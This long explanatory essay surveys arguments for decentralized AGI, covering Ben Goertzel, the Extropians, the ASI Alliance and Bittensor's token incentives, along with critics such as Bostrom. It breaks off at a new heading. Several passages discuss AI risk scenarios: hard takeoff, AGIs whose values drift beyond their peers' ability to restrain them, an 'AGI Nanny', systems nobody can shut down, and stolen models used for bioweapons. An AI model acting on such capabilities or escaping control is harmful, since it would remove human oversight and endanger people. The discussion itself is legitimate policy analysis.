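# Arguments for Decentralized AGI in Crypto-AI and Accelerationist Movements Since 2022

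## What decentralized AGI means and who argues for it

Decentralized AGI is artificial general intelligence that many parties develop, run or own, so that none of them controls it alone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Since the 1990s, some AI researchers among the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, have argued that no single company or state should control AGI. After 2022, the argument reached a much larger public through ventures that combine AI with cryptocurrency, a movement called effective accelerationism, and critics who accuse the leading AI companies and their would-be regulators of concentrating power.

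These groups all use the word "decentralized", but their plans differ. A system can be decentralized in one sense and entirely centralized in another, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from people switching between senses.

### The basic terms

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Frontier labs mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models.

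A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. Developers usually keep the training code and data private, so the common label "open source" overstates how open these models are. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, because other people will already have copies.

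A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where people can add notices but never remove them, and where the computers follow a set procedure to agree on the order of the notices. Programs called smart contracts can run on the blockchain and, for example, release a payment when a condition is met. A token is a tradable unit on the blockchain that may entitle its holder to payment, services or votes. The computers that maintain a blockchain earn tokens for their work, and on some blockchains they forfeit tokens if they cheat.

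Heavy computation is far too expensive to do on a blockchain, because every computer that checks the record has to repeat every calculation. Crypto-AI projects, which use a blockchain or token to organize, pay for or govern AI development, therefore normally run the model on ordinary machines elsewhere and use the blockchain to keep accounts and count votes.

### Four meanings of "decentralized"

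Allen and colleagues informally define a decentralized system as one over which no single entity or small cluster of entities has meaningful control. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which part of the system must be decentralized, and promoters often don't either. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, describes patients' scans stored across hundreds of computers, public voting on changes to a model, and automatic rewards for contributors all as features of decentralized AI. Someone could build any one of these without the others.

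The most familiar meaning of decentralized AGI is published weights. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released a model called Inkling and put its full weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Other organizations can now adapt Inkling with their own data and run it on infrastructure they control. Publishing the weights transfers control over how people use the model, but one company trained it and decided to release it. That company is already training more powerful successors, which it may or may not publish.

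Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* bases its case on that point. Pluralis, a startup that develops methods for collective training, argues that "open-source AI" today depends on rich companies giving weights away. Outsiders cannot inspect the data behind Llama or help make the next version, and training a model from scratch would cost them millions of dollars. Pluralis has an alternative to sell, but its description of what outsiders lack matches the distinction between open weights and open source in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

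States can have their own reasons to favour open weights, so publishing a model can weaken one centre of power while serving another. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) presents China's effort to spread cheap, near-frontier open-weight models as a response to constraints, largely from US export controls, and as a way to gain technological sovereignty.

"Decentralized" can also refer to training a model on computers in many places. In the most common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the sites then combine what the copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer algorithms reduce communication between the copies, often by a factor of up to 500, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

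Who benefits from AGI depends on who owns the computers. OpenAI used several data centers to train GPT-4.5, but it directed all of them and kept the weights. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, and reserve "decentralized" for runs on computers that a community supplies, without a central coordinator. Their example of a run with many contributors is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect organized in 2024. It was trained on machines on different continents that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, because in most networks a central server still merges the copies of the model or an organization assigns the work.

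Many parties can also train a model together without publishing it. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, describe a design in which each participant handles only part of the network and nobody ever holds a full set of weights. Reassembling the weights is supposed to take more computing power than training the model did. Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* makes the commercial argument that a model's value lies in its weights, so the contributors' ownership is worth nothing once somebody can copy the whole set. This kind of shared ownership conflicts with another meaning of decentralization, open weights, because it depends on keeping the weights secret.

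Shared ownership or voting is the meaning closest to cryptocurrency culture. The usual mechanism is token-weighted voting, which gives people more votes the more tokens they hold. Allen and colleagues call it inherently plutocratic, since whoever buys the most tokens gets the most say. They also identify a problem specific to AI. A vote can automatically change a program that runs on the blockchain, but if the vote concerns a model on somebody's server, a person has to carry out the decision, and there is not yet a mature way to prove that they did.

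A network governed by token votes can run entirely on closed models that its voters don't control. One example is Cortex.t, a subnet, or specialized branch, of Bittensor, a network that pays participants in tokens for AI work and governs its branches by token-weighted voting. According to Cortex.t's setup instructions from the period when Claude 3 was Anthropic's current model, both the participants who answered requests and those who checked the answers needed a working OpenAI key to operate. The instructions also required keys from Google and Anthropic. The branch needed very little computing power because it passed the work to these frontier labs. This example covers one branch at one time and is weak evidence about Bittensor as a whole.

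The promise of ownership can also be vague about what owners control. *Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive spoke of "community-owned AI" when it launched the model. Holders of the company's token got access to a service with free and paid tiers, and the prospect of investing in models and sharing their revenue. A share of revenue is a financial claim and need not include any power over how the model behaves.

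Finally, some people use "decentralized AGI" to mean a market with many rival developers. This requires only that no developer wins outright, not a blockchain or published weights. In February 2026 NEAR AI, an offshoot of the NEAR blockchain, began selling access to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while hiding its customers' identities from those companies. Customers could switch among the three models but could not download them or vote on how they worked. BetaNews' *Near AI's confidential computing platform lets companies run AI models securely* quotes NEAR AI's founder, Illia Polosukhin, as saying that "Everyone should own their AI." With these three models, customers gained valuable privacy and so more control over their conversations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept control of the models.

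### The Extropians

The preference for order without a central planner predates these systems. It had a devoted following among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement of the 1990s that favoured rapid technological progress. Their leading writer was Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) urged transhumanists to respect "spontaneous order", which emerges from many separate actions without anyone designing it. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made it one of the movement's five principles, citing evolution, ecosystems, the brain and above all the free market. He argued mainly that market prices carry more information than any person or organization could gather, and so "No group of experts can understand and control the endless complexity" of a society. He hoped for power spread among autonomous agents whose plans the market would coordinate.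 He expected this to replace democracy as well as authoritarian rule, so his position differs from that of people who want the public to vote on AI. By *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". The 1996 text lists AI among the coming technologies but does not discuss who should own it.

### Why the argument spread after 2022

The case for decentralized AGI predates ChatGPT. Crypto-AI projects already existed, and the first known newsletter of effective accelerationism dates from May 2022, six months before OpenAI released the chatbot. ChatGPT gave a general audience a reason to care, because millions of people could now use a system that wrote essays and code, but only on one company's terms. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the details of the model's design.

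A few organizations also controlled the hardware behind such models. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few organizations can pay for that. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes the market for rented computing power as an oligopoly of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with high costs for customers who want to switch.

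This has changed little at the frontier. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published a study based on 36 interviews with people who build or examine alternatives to concentrated AI. It found working systems at every layer of the industry except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. Its conclusion is optimistic because most of the alternatives do not need to match the frontier. The two exceptions look more serious for AGI, at least if building it requires frontier-scale training.

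People disagree about whether the concentration of computing power is a problem or an opportunity. Large clusters are easy to find and have few owners, so many governance researchers see them as the most practical place for governments to apply rules. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) treats the same concentration as a bottleneck to remove. The argument is that networks of small actors could train capable models outside the big data centres if developers can break training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. This would remove both a monopolist's advantage and a regulator's means of control.

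In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. To people already wary of OpenAI, this sounded like a market leader asking the government to decide who could compete with it. By August a presentation later published by the Oklahoma Senate (2023) had used this suspicion to promote Bittensor. It included quotations about Altman's call for regulation and OpenAI's shortage of chips, along with a claim by two industry analysts that OpenAI hid GPT-4's design because rivals could replicate it. According to one of the quotations, Altman wanted rules for future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones.

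### The parties and their fears

The main parties differ most clearly in what each is trying to prevent:

- AGI builders such as Ben Goertzel, the researcher who founded the crypto-AI project SingularityNET, fear that one company or government will own the first AGI and bend it to narrow ends.
- Founders of crypto-AI projects fear that everyone else will have to rent intelligence from a handful of firms, which will keep the profits and the users' data.
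- Effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want faster AI progress and think the risk of extinction from AI negligible, fear that governments and cautious labs will bring that progress to a halt.
- Critics of the frontier labs and of AI regulation fear regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules for their own benefit.
- Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, fears both a catastrophe from advanced AI and the concentration of power that an attempt to prevent one might produce; his defensive accelerationism (d/acc) would speed up defensive and decentralizing technologies first.
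- AI safety researchers, including some at the frontier labs, fear dangerous systems that nobody can recall or shut down, a problem that Kryś and colleagues say developers of decentralized AI have themselves acknowledged without finding a clear solution.

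## The AGI builders' case for open and distributed development

Ben Goertzel has argued for decentralized AGI since the early days of the web. He helped organize AGI as a research field in the 2000s, and he now leads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference. He is also trying to build AGI himself, so he argues as a competitor as well as a theorist. His writings over the years add up to this argument:

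1. AGI is coming, and no government or company can stop it.
2. What kind of mind it becomes depends heavily on who builds it and what they use it for.
3. Companies and governments will use it for profit and military power, and human welfare will come second.
4. A small group that keeps AGI to itself for everyone's good will not keep it safe for long.
5. So AGI should grow in an open network in which many people take part and nobody owns the whole.

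### How strong the premises are

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argue that nobody can stop AGI. Once some achievement convinces the public that human-level AGI is near, they say, countries that hold back will lose out to those that continue. A secret AI programme is also much easier to hide than a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from far away. A ban would have to distinguish AGI research from ordinary software, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on a test for progress toward AGI. If some countries flouted the ban, AGI might come first from the developers least interested in ethics.

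The point about detection has become less convincing, because the largest training runs now draw more power than a small city. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel accepts that governments could in principle watch and limit AGI if it needs giant machines, but he expects that it doesn't. His system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning and programs that improve by trial and selection. He says it can run on ordinary computers scattered around the world.

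So far the strongest systems have come from big data centres. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition or test. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive tasks, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between steps. Whether or not Astra counts as AGI, Hyperon has produced nothing comparable yet.

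The second premise came up in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate in which Liron Shapira raised the standard worry that a highly intelligent system could have any values at all. Goertzel replied that this is probably true in principle but hardly matters, because nobody picks minds at random. Builders pass on their goals and culture, much as parents do. He said he had worked out a mathematical argument that a well-designed AGI that starts out compassionate will probably stay that way as it rewrites itself. He had also tried, and failed, to convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would turn kind. If he is right about both, it matters a great deal who builds the first AGI.

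Other AGI researchers reject this premise for opposite reasons. Goertzel and Pitt cite Hugo de Garis, who thinks a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about human benefit, and Mark Waser, who thinks greater intelligence leads to more cooperation. If either is right, open development loses most of its value as a way to shape AGI's character.

Goertzel supports the third premise by arguing that a corporation exists to reward its shareholders and a state seeks its own dominance, so even a sincere safety team works for an organization with some other goal. A lab can train its model to favour defence over attack, but its customers, which may include armies, decide how to use it. Goertzel and Pitt expect that outsiders will subvert or coerce well-meaning secret groups, or that members will defect for money or power.

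These are good reasons to distrust closed development, but they don't show that an open network would do better. Goertzel concedes that the best-resourced participants distort open ecosystems and that large token holders can capture votes. He argues by comparison, asking Shapira whether he would rather fear many groups in every country, each with human-level AGI, or Trump, Xi and Putin with one each. He expects the greatest danger between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, and he doesn't expect a benevolent world government to form in time. But his comparison omits many other options, including several labs under outside inspection, which is closer to what the labs themselves propose.

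### From the early web to the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel told Shapira that he became convinced "as soon as the web became a thing". He pictured an AI whose parts would sit on machines all over the world and coordinate without a central owner. He found people to discuss this with on the Extropians' email list, but most of them struck him as right-wing libertarians, whereas he considered himself "sort of an anarcho-socialist".

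Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of that list, once visited Goertzel's first AI company, Webmind, to tell its staff to stop their work. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel became the institute's director of research. The institute's new leadership then lost interest in OpenCog, and by 2012 the institute preferred closed development.

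In 2010, commenters on Goertzel's blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in October with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

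Goertzel could not find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together. According to his version, a mind picked at random would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into disregarding them. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast, which is called a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff from an unproven design will probably produce something that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

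He agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises, but the only one he found fairly plausible was the point about random minds. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists may revise the laws that the proof assumes, nobody knows how to write "safety" as a precise goal, and he suspected that any mind efficient enough to build would be partly unpredictable. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their ethics by experiment, and then letting humanity decide whether to continue or pause.

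Goertzel's complaint about the burden of proof is fair, since the institute had published little to show that what was possible was also likely. But he partly missed the point about fragile values. The institute's supporters worried less that an AGI would drift away from human values than that its programmers would fail to capture them in the first place, and the survival of human values through history doesn't address that worry.

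The essay also does little to support openness. Goertzel wrote that he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about hard takeoffs. Publishing an AGI's code makes that danger worse, so he needed another reason to publish it.

### Nine proposals for a friendlier AGI

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt give several reasons for open development, although they expressly decline to argue rigorously that it is safer. They distrust self-appointed elites, think that a public project attracts better criticism, and believe that secret groups get infiltrated or fall apart. They acknowledge the risk that terrorists will use the code to build something terrible, but take some comfort that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because they rarely have the skill to turn it into working technology. AGI could supply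 that skill, so this observation, though sensible in 2012, is a poor guide to the risks of AGI.

The paper's main aim is to improve the odds, since Goertzel and Pitt don't believe anyone can guarantee that AGI will be friendly to humans. They make nine proposals:

1. Build the system so that it can combine several kinds of ethical knowledge, including remembered cases, empathy, explicit principles and good habits.
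2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, in stages, as people teach children.
3. Give it stable top-level goals from which it works out its other goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with close human involvement.
5. Connect it tightly to the "Global Brain", meaning the combined system of people, computers and the internet.
6. Help people with deeply opposed views reach a consensus that can guide the AGI.
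7. Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another.
8. Develop the theory of AGI ethics in step with the software.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

A closed lab could adopt most of this list. Wide participation matters most for the search for consensus. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a blend of views in which each party can recognize enough of its own, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. Their model was a method negotiators had used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. They hoped that new internet tools could do this for the whole world, but admitted that Twitter was having the opposite effect.

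Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge a weakness in the community of AGIs. If most members share roughly the same ethics, they can restrain one that goes wrong, but not one that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest while its values change. Goertzel and Pitt hope that the others would notice in time. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects progress to speed up once a human-level AGI can revise its own code and design its own hardware. Faster progress would give the other AGIs less time to notice such a change.

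Goertzel and Pitt advised building AGI soon because computers keep improving, so the same AGI ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. They argued that an early start would give ethical theory time to keep up, before people less concerned with ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Whatever its merits then, the argument no longer applies, because companies now have the computing power that Goertzel and Pitt were worried about.

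Goertzel and Pitt also discuss an idea that directly conflicts with decentralization, an "AGI Nanny". This would be a human-level AGI with the power to watch and police the world and to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence too early. They see no reason in principle why it couldn't work, but they have no answer to their own question of how it could come to power ethically.

### A network that nobody can copy

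Goertzel launched SingularityNET in 2017 as a blockchain-based network where AI programs by different developers could work together. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, the present plan is to run Hyperon on community-owned computers and coordinate the work with tokens and a new blockchain called ASI:Chain. The blockchain is named after the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of crypto-AI projects that Goertzel helped found.

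*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* is his most careful defence of this plan. He no longer relies on a general preference for openness, and says plainly that decentralization is not automatically safe. It depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

- whether AGI needs giant computers
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how fast it improves itself
- whether somebody can take a copy and run it alone
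- whether the shared network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI helps attackers or defenders more
- whether the people in charge are both well-meaning and competent

This improves on the earlier versions because a critic can see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

Goertzel considers copying the central problem. Anyone can download ordinary open weights, train away the safety behaviour and run the result, and he has no more faith in "an uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights" than in a secretive lab. He expects his network to be different because much of its intelligence would lie in the live system: a shared model of the world that all the parts keep updating, records of which agents are trustworthy, and the cooperation among them. Someone who copied the code would not get these, and the network would keep improving as more people joined. Pluralis has a similar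 plan for models whose full weights nobody ever holds. Both approaches are far from publishing everything, since they depend on some valuable part that outsiders can't take.

He also claims that people could inspect Hyperon more easily than a standard language model, because they could read its chains of logical inference and the programs it evolves. That would be an advantage if Hyperon reached AGI by those methods. But the advantage comes from the logical design, which a company could also build in private.

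### The Linux and internet analogies

Goertzel and Pitt use Linux, the free operating system, as their example of open development, and quote the programmer Eric Raymond's "Linus's law" that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Thousands of strangers have improved Linux, and much of the world's computing now runs on it. If openness makes software reliable, it may do the same for AGI.

The comparison works best for the parts of an AI that people can read. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty line, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers in a neural network. Goertzel calls such networks black boxes, so the comparison fits his hybrid design better than the open-weight models most people can get today.

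Cost is a bigger problem. A volunteer can contribute to Linux with a laptop. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts today's AI with the computers of the 1970s, which were getting smaller and more widely distributed. AI models improve with more computation, data and power, so they are getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. Linux itself is also only partly decentralized. Anyone may copy and alter the code, but Linus Torvalds and a hierarchy of maintainers decide what goes into the official version.

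The internet was Goertzel's original inspiration, and he still cites its domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Many organizations run parts of that system, but a single body, ICANN, coordinates the top of it. More importantly, although anyone can still set up a website, a few companies came to dominate search, social media and the rental of computing power. Tyson's *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI* gives a more accurate version of the analogy, in which a tension between central dominance and open systems shaped the internet and is now building in AI. On that reading, the internet shows that an open system can grow enormous, but that open protocols don't stop a few firms from taking control of what matters most to users.

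### Capabilities that nobody can take back

The main objection to open AGI is that a lab cannot take back what it has published, even if somebody later discovers a catastrophic use for it. With so much uncertainty about AGI, the case for waiting is strong.

The best-known academic treatment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), adds a second worry. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably beneficial, but that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrives. A leader with rivals close behind can't adopt a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance without risking its lead.

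Goertzel replies that secrecy doesn't work for long. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* he argues that spies and reverse engineering will spread a leading lab's capabilities to everyone within months. He thinks the only choice left is how AGI spreads, and that the safest way is through a network that stays ahead of any stolen copy, with thousands of people watching for attacks and quickly fixing weaknesses.

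This argument has some merit, but a delay of months is worth having if defenders use it to patch software or prepare vaccines. The promise that the network will stay ahead is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a stolen copy doesn't have to be the best AI in the world to be dangerous. Goertzel acknowledges this himself, imagining terrorists who use an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a bioweapon. He admits that no response, however fast, can recall a pathogen once it is released. He also admits that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, and that he has no proven way to stop a faction from capturing the network's governance. He promises a technical answer to the copying problem, "cryptographic laterality", in a second part. Until somebody shows that it works, the objection stands for the most dangerous capabilities.

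Goertzel's answer to Bostrom's point about racing is weaker. Shapira asked what he would do with a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expects his group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and doubling everyone's speed would preserve that order. This is how a competitor reasons in the race Bostrom described, and the head of any frontier lab could give the same answer.

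### Sanders, Amodei and the right hands

Goertzel's distrust of governments shaped his reply to US Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026. *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sanders had advocated government control of the major AI firms, and that Goertzel opposed government ownership and called for a collaborative, open-source and decentralized route to AGI.

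The bill Sanders unveiled two weeks later would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a fund under an independent commission (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). It stopped well short of nationalization. Sanders estimated the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year for payments to Americans and services such as health care.

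Sanders and Goertzel both think that a few companies should not keep the gains from AI. Sanders would mainly spread the money, while Goertzel wants to spread control over how people build the technology. The bill could spread the money without changing who trains the models. Goertzel has reason to fear the state, since a future government could pressure or replace the commission. His better objection, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, is to ask who will provide a basic income in the Central African Republic. An American fund won't provide one there, and an open network wouldn't automatically do so either.

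In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the frontier labs to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, agreed that much of the worry was reasonable but thought it was mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argued that grandiosity and self-protection can overtake any person, company or country under pressure, and said that this had happened to him more than once. He therefore considered it less important to find the right people to control AGI. This argument against exclusive control is stronger than the claim that companies are greedy, because it applies even to a lab full of decent people. But it is hard to reconcile with his wish for everyone to speed up, which rested on the belief that his own group would win.

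### Other AGI builders

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, agrees with Goertzel about openness. Goertzel's website lists Hibbard's 2008 paper on open-source AI and an article the two wrote with colleagues to promote a petition for transparent AI. Hibbard had also argued for government regulation of AGI, which is compatible with making its code public, but Goertzel and Pitt asked whether regulation would just drive research abroad or underground. Newer groups have money to spend on open development. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) reports that the foundation objects to a handful of corporations controlling the future of intelligence.

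The frontier labs mostly reject Goertzel's conclusion. By his account, Anthropic wants several labs in different countries to be able to pause together and check that the others have stopped, while OpenAI wants the United States to stay ahead and strengthen its government's safety institution. Both plans assume that a limited number of identifiable developers will build AGI.

Google researchers Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, which is close to what Goertzel imagined in the early days of the web. But a single company can own all the agents in such a society and run them entirely in its own data centres.

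## How crypto-AI projects adopted the argument

Ben Goertzel wanted AGI to grow in a decentralized network because he thought this would give it a better character. Most crypto-AI projects share his conclusion for a different reason. They promise AI that no company can own, censor or take away from its users. They also offer a way for people without a company's money to pay for the computers, a problem that open-source AGI projects had never solved.

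Few projects swapped one argument for the other. SingularityNET talked about benevolent AGI when it launched in 2017 and still does. The newer claims mostly came from other projects, whose founders cared more about markets, privacy or censorship.

### The ASI Alliance

The Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance combined the old argument with the new one. SingularityNET announced it on 27 March 2024 with Fetch.ai, which makes software agents that act for their users, and Ocean Protocol, which built a marketplace for data. According to *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are so great that it "must therefore be decentralized". The three projects wanted to offer researchers, companies and governments an alternative to big technology firms'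 products. They warned that those firms could lock customers in, bias their AI, or close people's accounts, depriving them of their followers and intellectual property.

The projects' argument includes Goertzel's old concern about who controls AGI, which he repeated in DailyCoin's *SingularityNet Confirms Groundbreaking AI Merger to ASI Token*, saying that no party "with their own biased interests" should own it. But the warnings about closed accounts apply equally well to Facebook, and a network could protect everyone's account without making AGI any kinder. The projects also didn't explain why only decentralization could spread the benefits, when a tax like the one Bernie Sanders later proposed might spread them too.

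The merger was essentially a token exchange. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would become the new ASI token at a rate of one to one. Holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could exchange each one for about 0.433 ASI, at a fixed rate and with no deadline. This required 1.48 billion new tokens, bringing the total to 2.63 billion.

The projects valued the alliance at $7.5 billion by multiplying the market price, about $2.85, by the number of tokens that would exist. They could not spend that sum on chips. The merger raised no new funds because the new tokens went to people who gave up old ones, and selling billions of dollars' worth of ASI would have pushed the price down. The alliance still planned to use the token's scale to obtain chips and energy, which was the token's main purpose besides paying for the members' services.

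The founders argued that they had to combine because competing required immense resources and the whole technology, from data to agents, had to fit together. Frontier labs justify their size in much the same way. The alliance tried to reach that scale without a single owner. Each project kept its own legal foundation, leadership and treasury, and could leave when it liked. A council of four founders would govern the alliance, with Fetch.ai's Humayun Sheikh as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. This loose arrangement allowed the membership to change, and ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* now lists Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and the computing project CUDOS as the members, without Ocean.

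### Tokens in place of a company's capital

The economic argument for tokens is more original than the political one. It goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI needs computing power, data and skilled people, and somebody has to pay for them long before there is anything to sell.
2. A company gets the money from investors. It can promise them a return because it will keep the model to itself and charge for access.
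3. An open project gives its model away, so investors have little reason to fund it.
4. A network can create its own token and pay contributors in new tokens instead of cash. Strangers can then supply computers, data or models without anyone having to hire them.
5. The tokens have a price because other people buy them, either to use the network's services or because they expect the price to rise.
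6. Contributors sell some tokens to cover their costs and keep the rest, which gives them a stake in what they are building.
7. As the network improves, it attracts more customers. Their demand raises the price of the token, and the higher price attracts more contributors.

Coinone, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, makes a version of this argument in its guide to the token of Sentient, a project that wants communities to own AI models. Coinone says closed companies monopolize funding because they can sell a black box that people can't easily get elsewhere. The token is supposed to give open-source developers a comparable source of funding.

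Token buyers therefore provide the funding that venture capitalists otherwise would. Existing holders also pay, because every new token reduces their share of the total. Until there are enough customers, nearly all the money comes from people betting on the price. Supporters are comfortable with this. In *The Bittensor standard*, an essay on the website of the crypto-AI network Bittensor, Timo writes that speculation on a network's future pays for the work that brings that future about, and compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

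Timo's evidence is Bitcoin, which pays strangers in new coins for running calculations that secure its records. Together they built what he describes as by far the largest pool of computation working towards a common objective. This is good evidence that tokens can attract hardware, but much weaker evidence that they can produce good AI, because any computer can check a Bitcoin calculation almost instantly and nobody can check the quality of an essay or a medical answer that way. Timo accepts that this is hard, and says that skilled, well-funded teams study the networks' public code for ways to collect rewards without doing what the designers wanted.

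### Bittensor's market for intelligence

Bittensor, which launched in 2021, is the most developed attempt to solve that problem. In the network's white paper, *Bittensor*, Rao blamed the concentration of AI on how researchers measure it. Rao argued that standard tests reward only the large model that scores highest. Engineers working alone can't earn money from a smaller model that does something unusual well, so a few large corporations end up controlling the best AI. Rao proposed a market in which AI systems would price one another, and a model would earn more if the others would do worse without it.

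The obvious way to cheat was for a group of participants to vote for themselves, since the blockchain had access to their votes but not their models. Rao therefore reduced the rewards of anyone whom the holders of most of the stake did not trust. Stake is the tokens people lock up in the network, which determine how much their votes count.

The blockchain now creates half a TAO, Bittensor's main token, every 12 seconds, or about 3,600 TAO a day, and divides it among the subnets, the network's specialized branches. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that each subnet also has its own token, which people can trade for TAO. Of the new subnet tokens set aside for participants, 18% go to the subnet's owner, 41% to the "miners" who do the AI work, and 41% to the "validators" who grade it and the people who stake tokens with them. If three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, they might give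 one miner 20%, 30% and 90% of their marks, respectively. The third validator may be helping a friend. The network caps each mark at the highest level that validators with about half the stake gave or exceeded, so it cuts the 90% to 30%. This lowers the miner's stake-weighted average from 41% to 26% and reduces its pay. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* adds that the overgenerous validator can also lose income, because validators earn more when their marks are close to the others' marks.

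This is a defence against a dishonest minority, but it rewards agreement among large holders, who can agree on a bad answer. Rao's protection against collusion also stops working once a group has more than half the stake. If validators submit no valid marks, the network pays people according to their stake, even though nothing on the subnet is being graded.

Traders also largely determine which kinds of AI work get money, because since June 2026 a subnet's share of new TAO has depended mainly on the average price of its token. If two subnets are otherwise alike but one's token costs twice as much, that subnet gets twice as much new TAO. To make it harder for a group to collect rewards by buying a token briefly, the network averages prices over time, and the average adjusts especially slowly for new subnets.

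TAO is meant to pay for work and give holders influence over what counts as good work. Investors took an interest early. In November 2024 the crypto investor Barry Silbert started a company, Yuma, to help people build subnets. Fortune (2024) put the total value of TAO at about $3.5 billion and reported that Silbert hoped the number of subnets would grow from around 60 to thousands.

### Sentient and the loyal model

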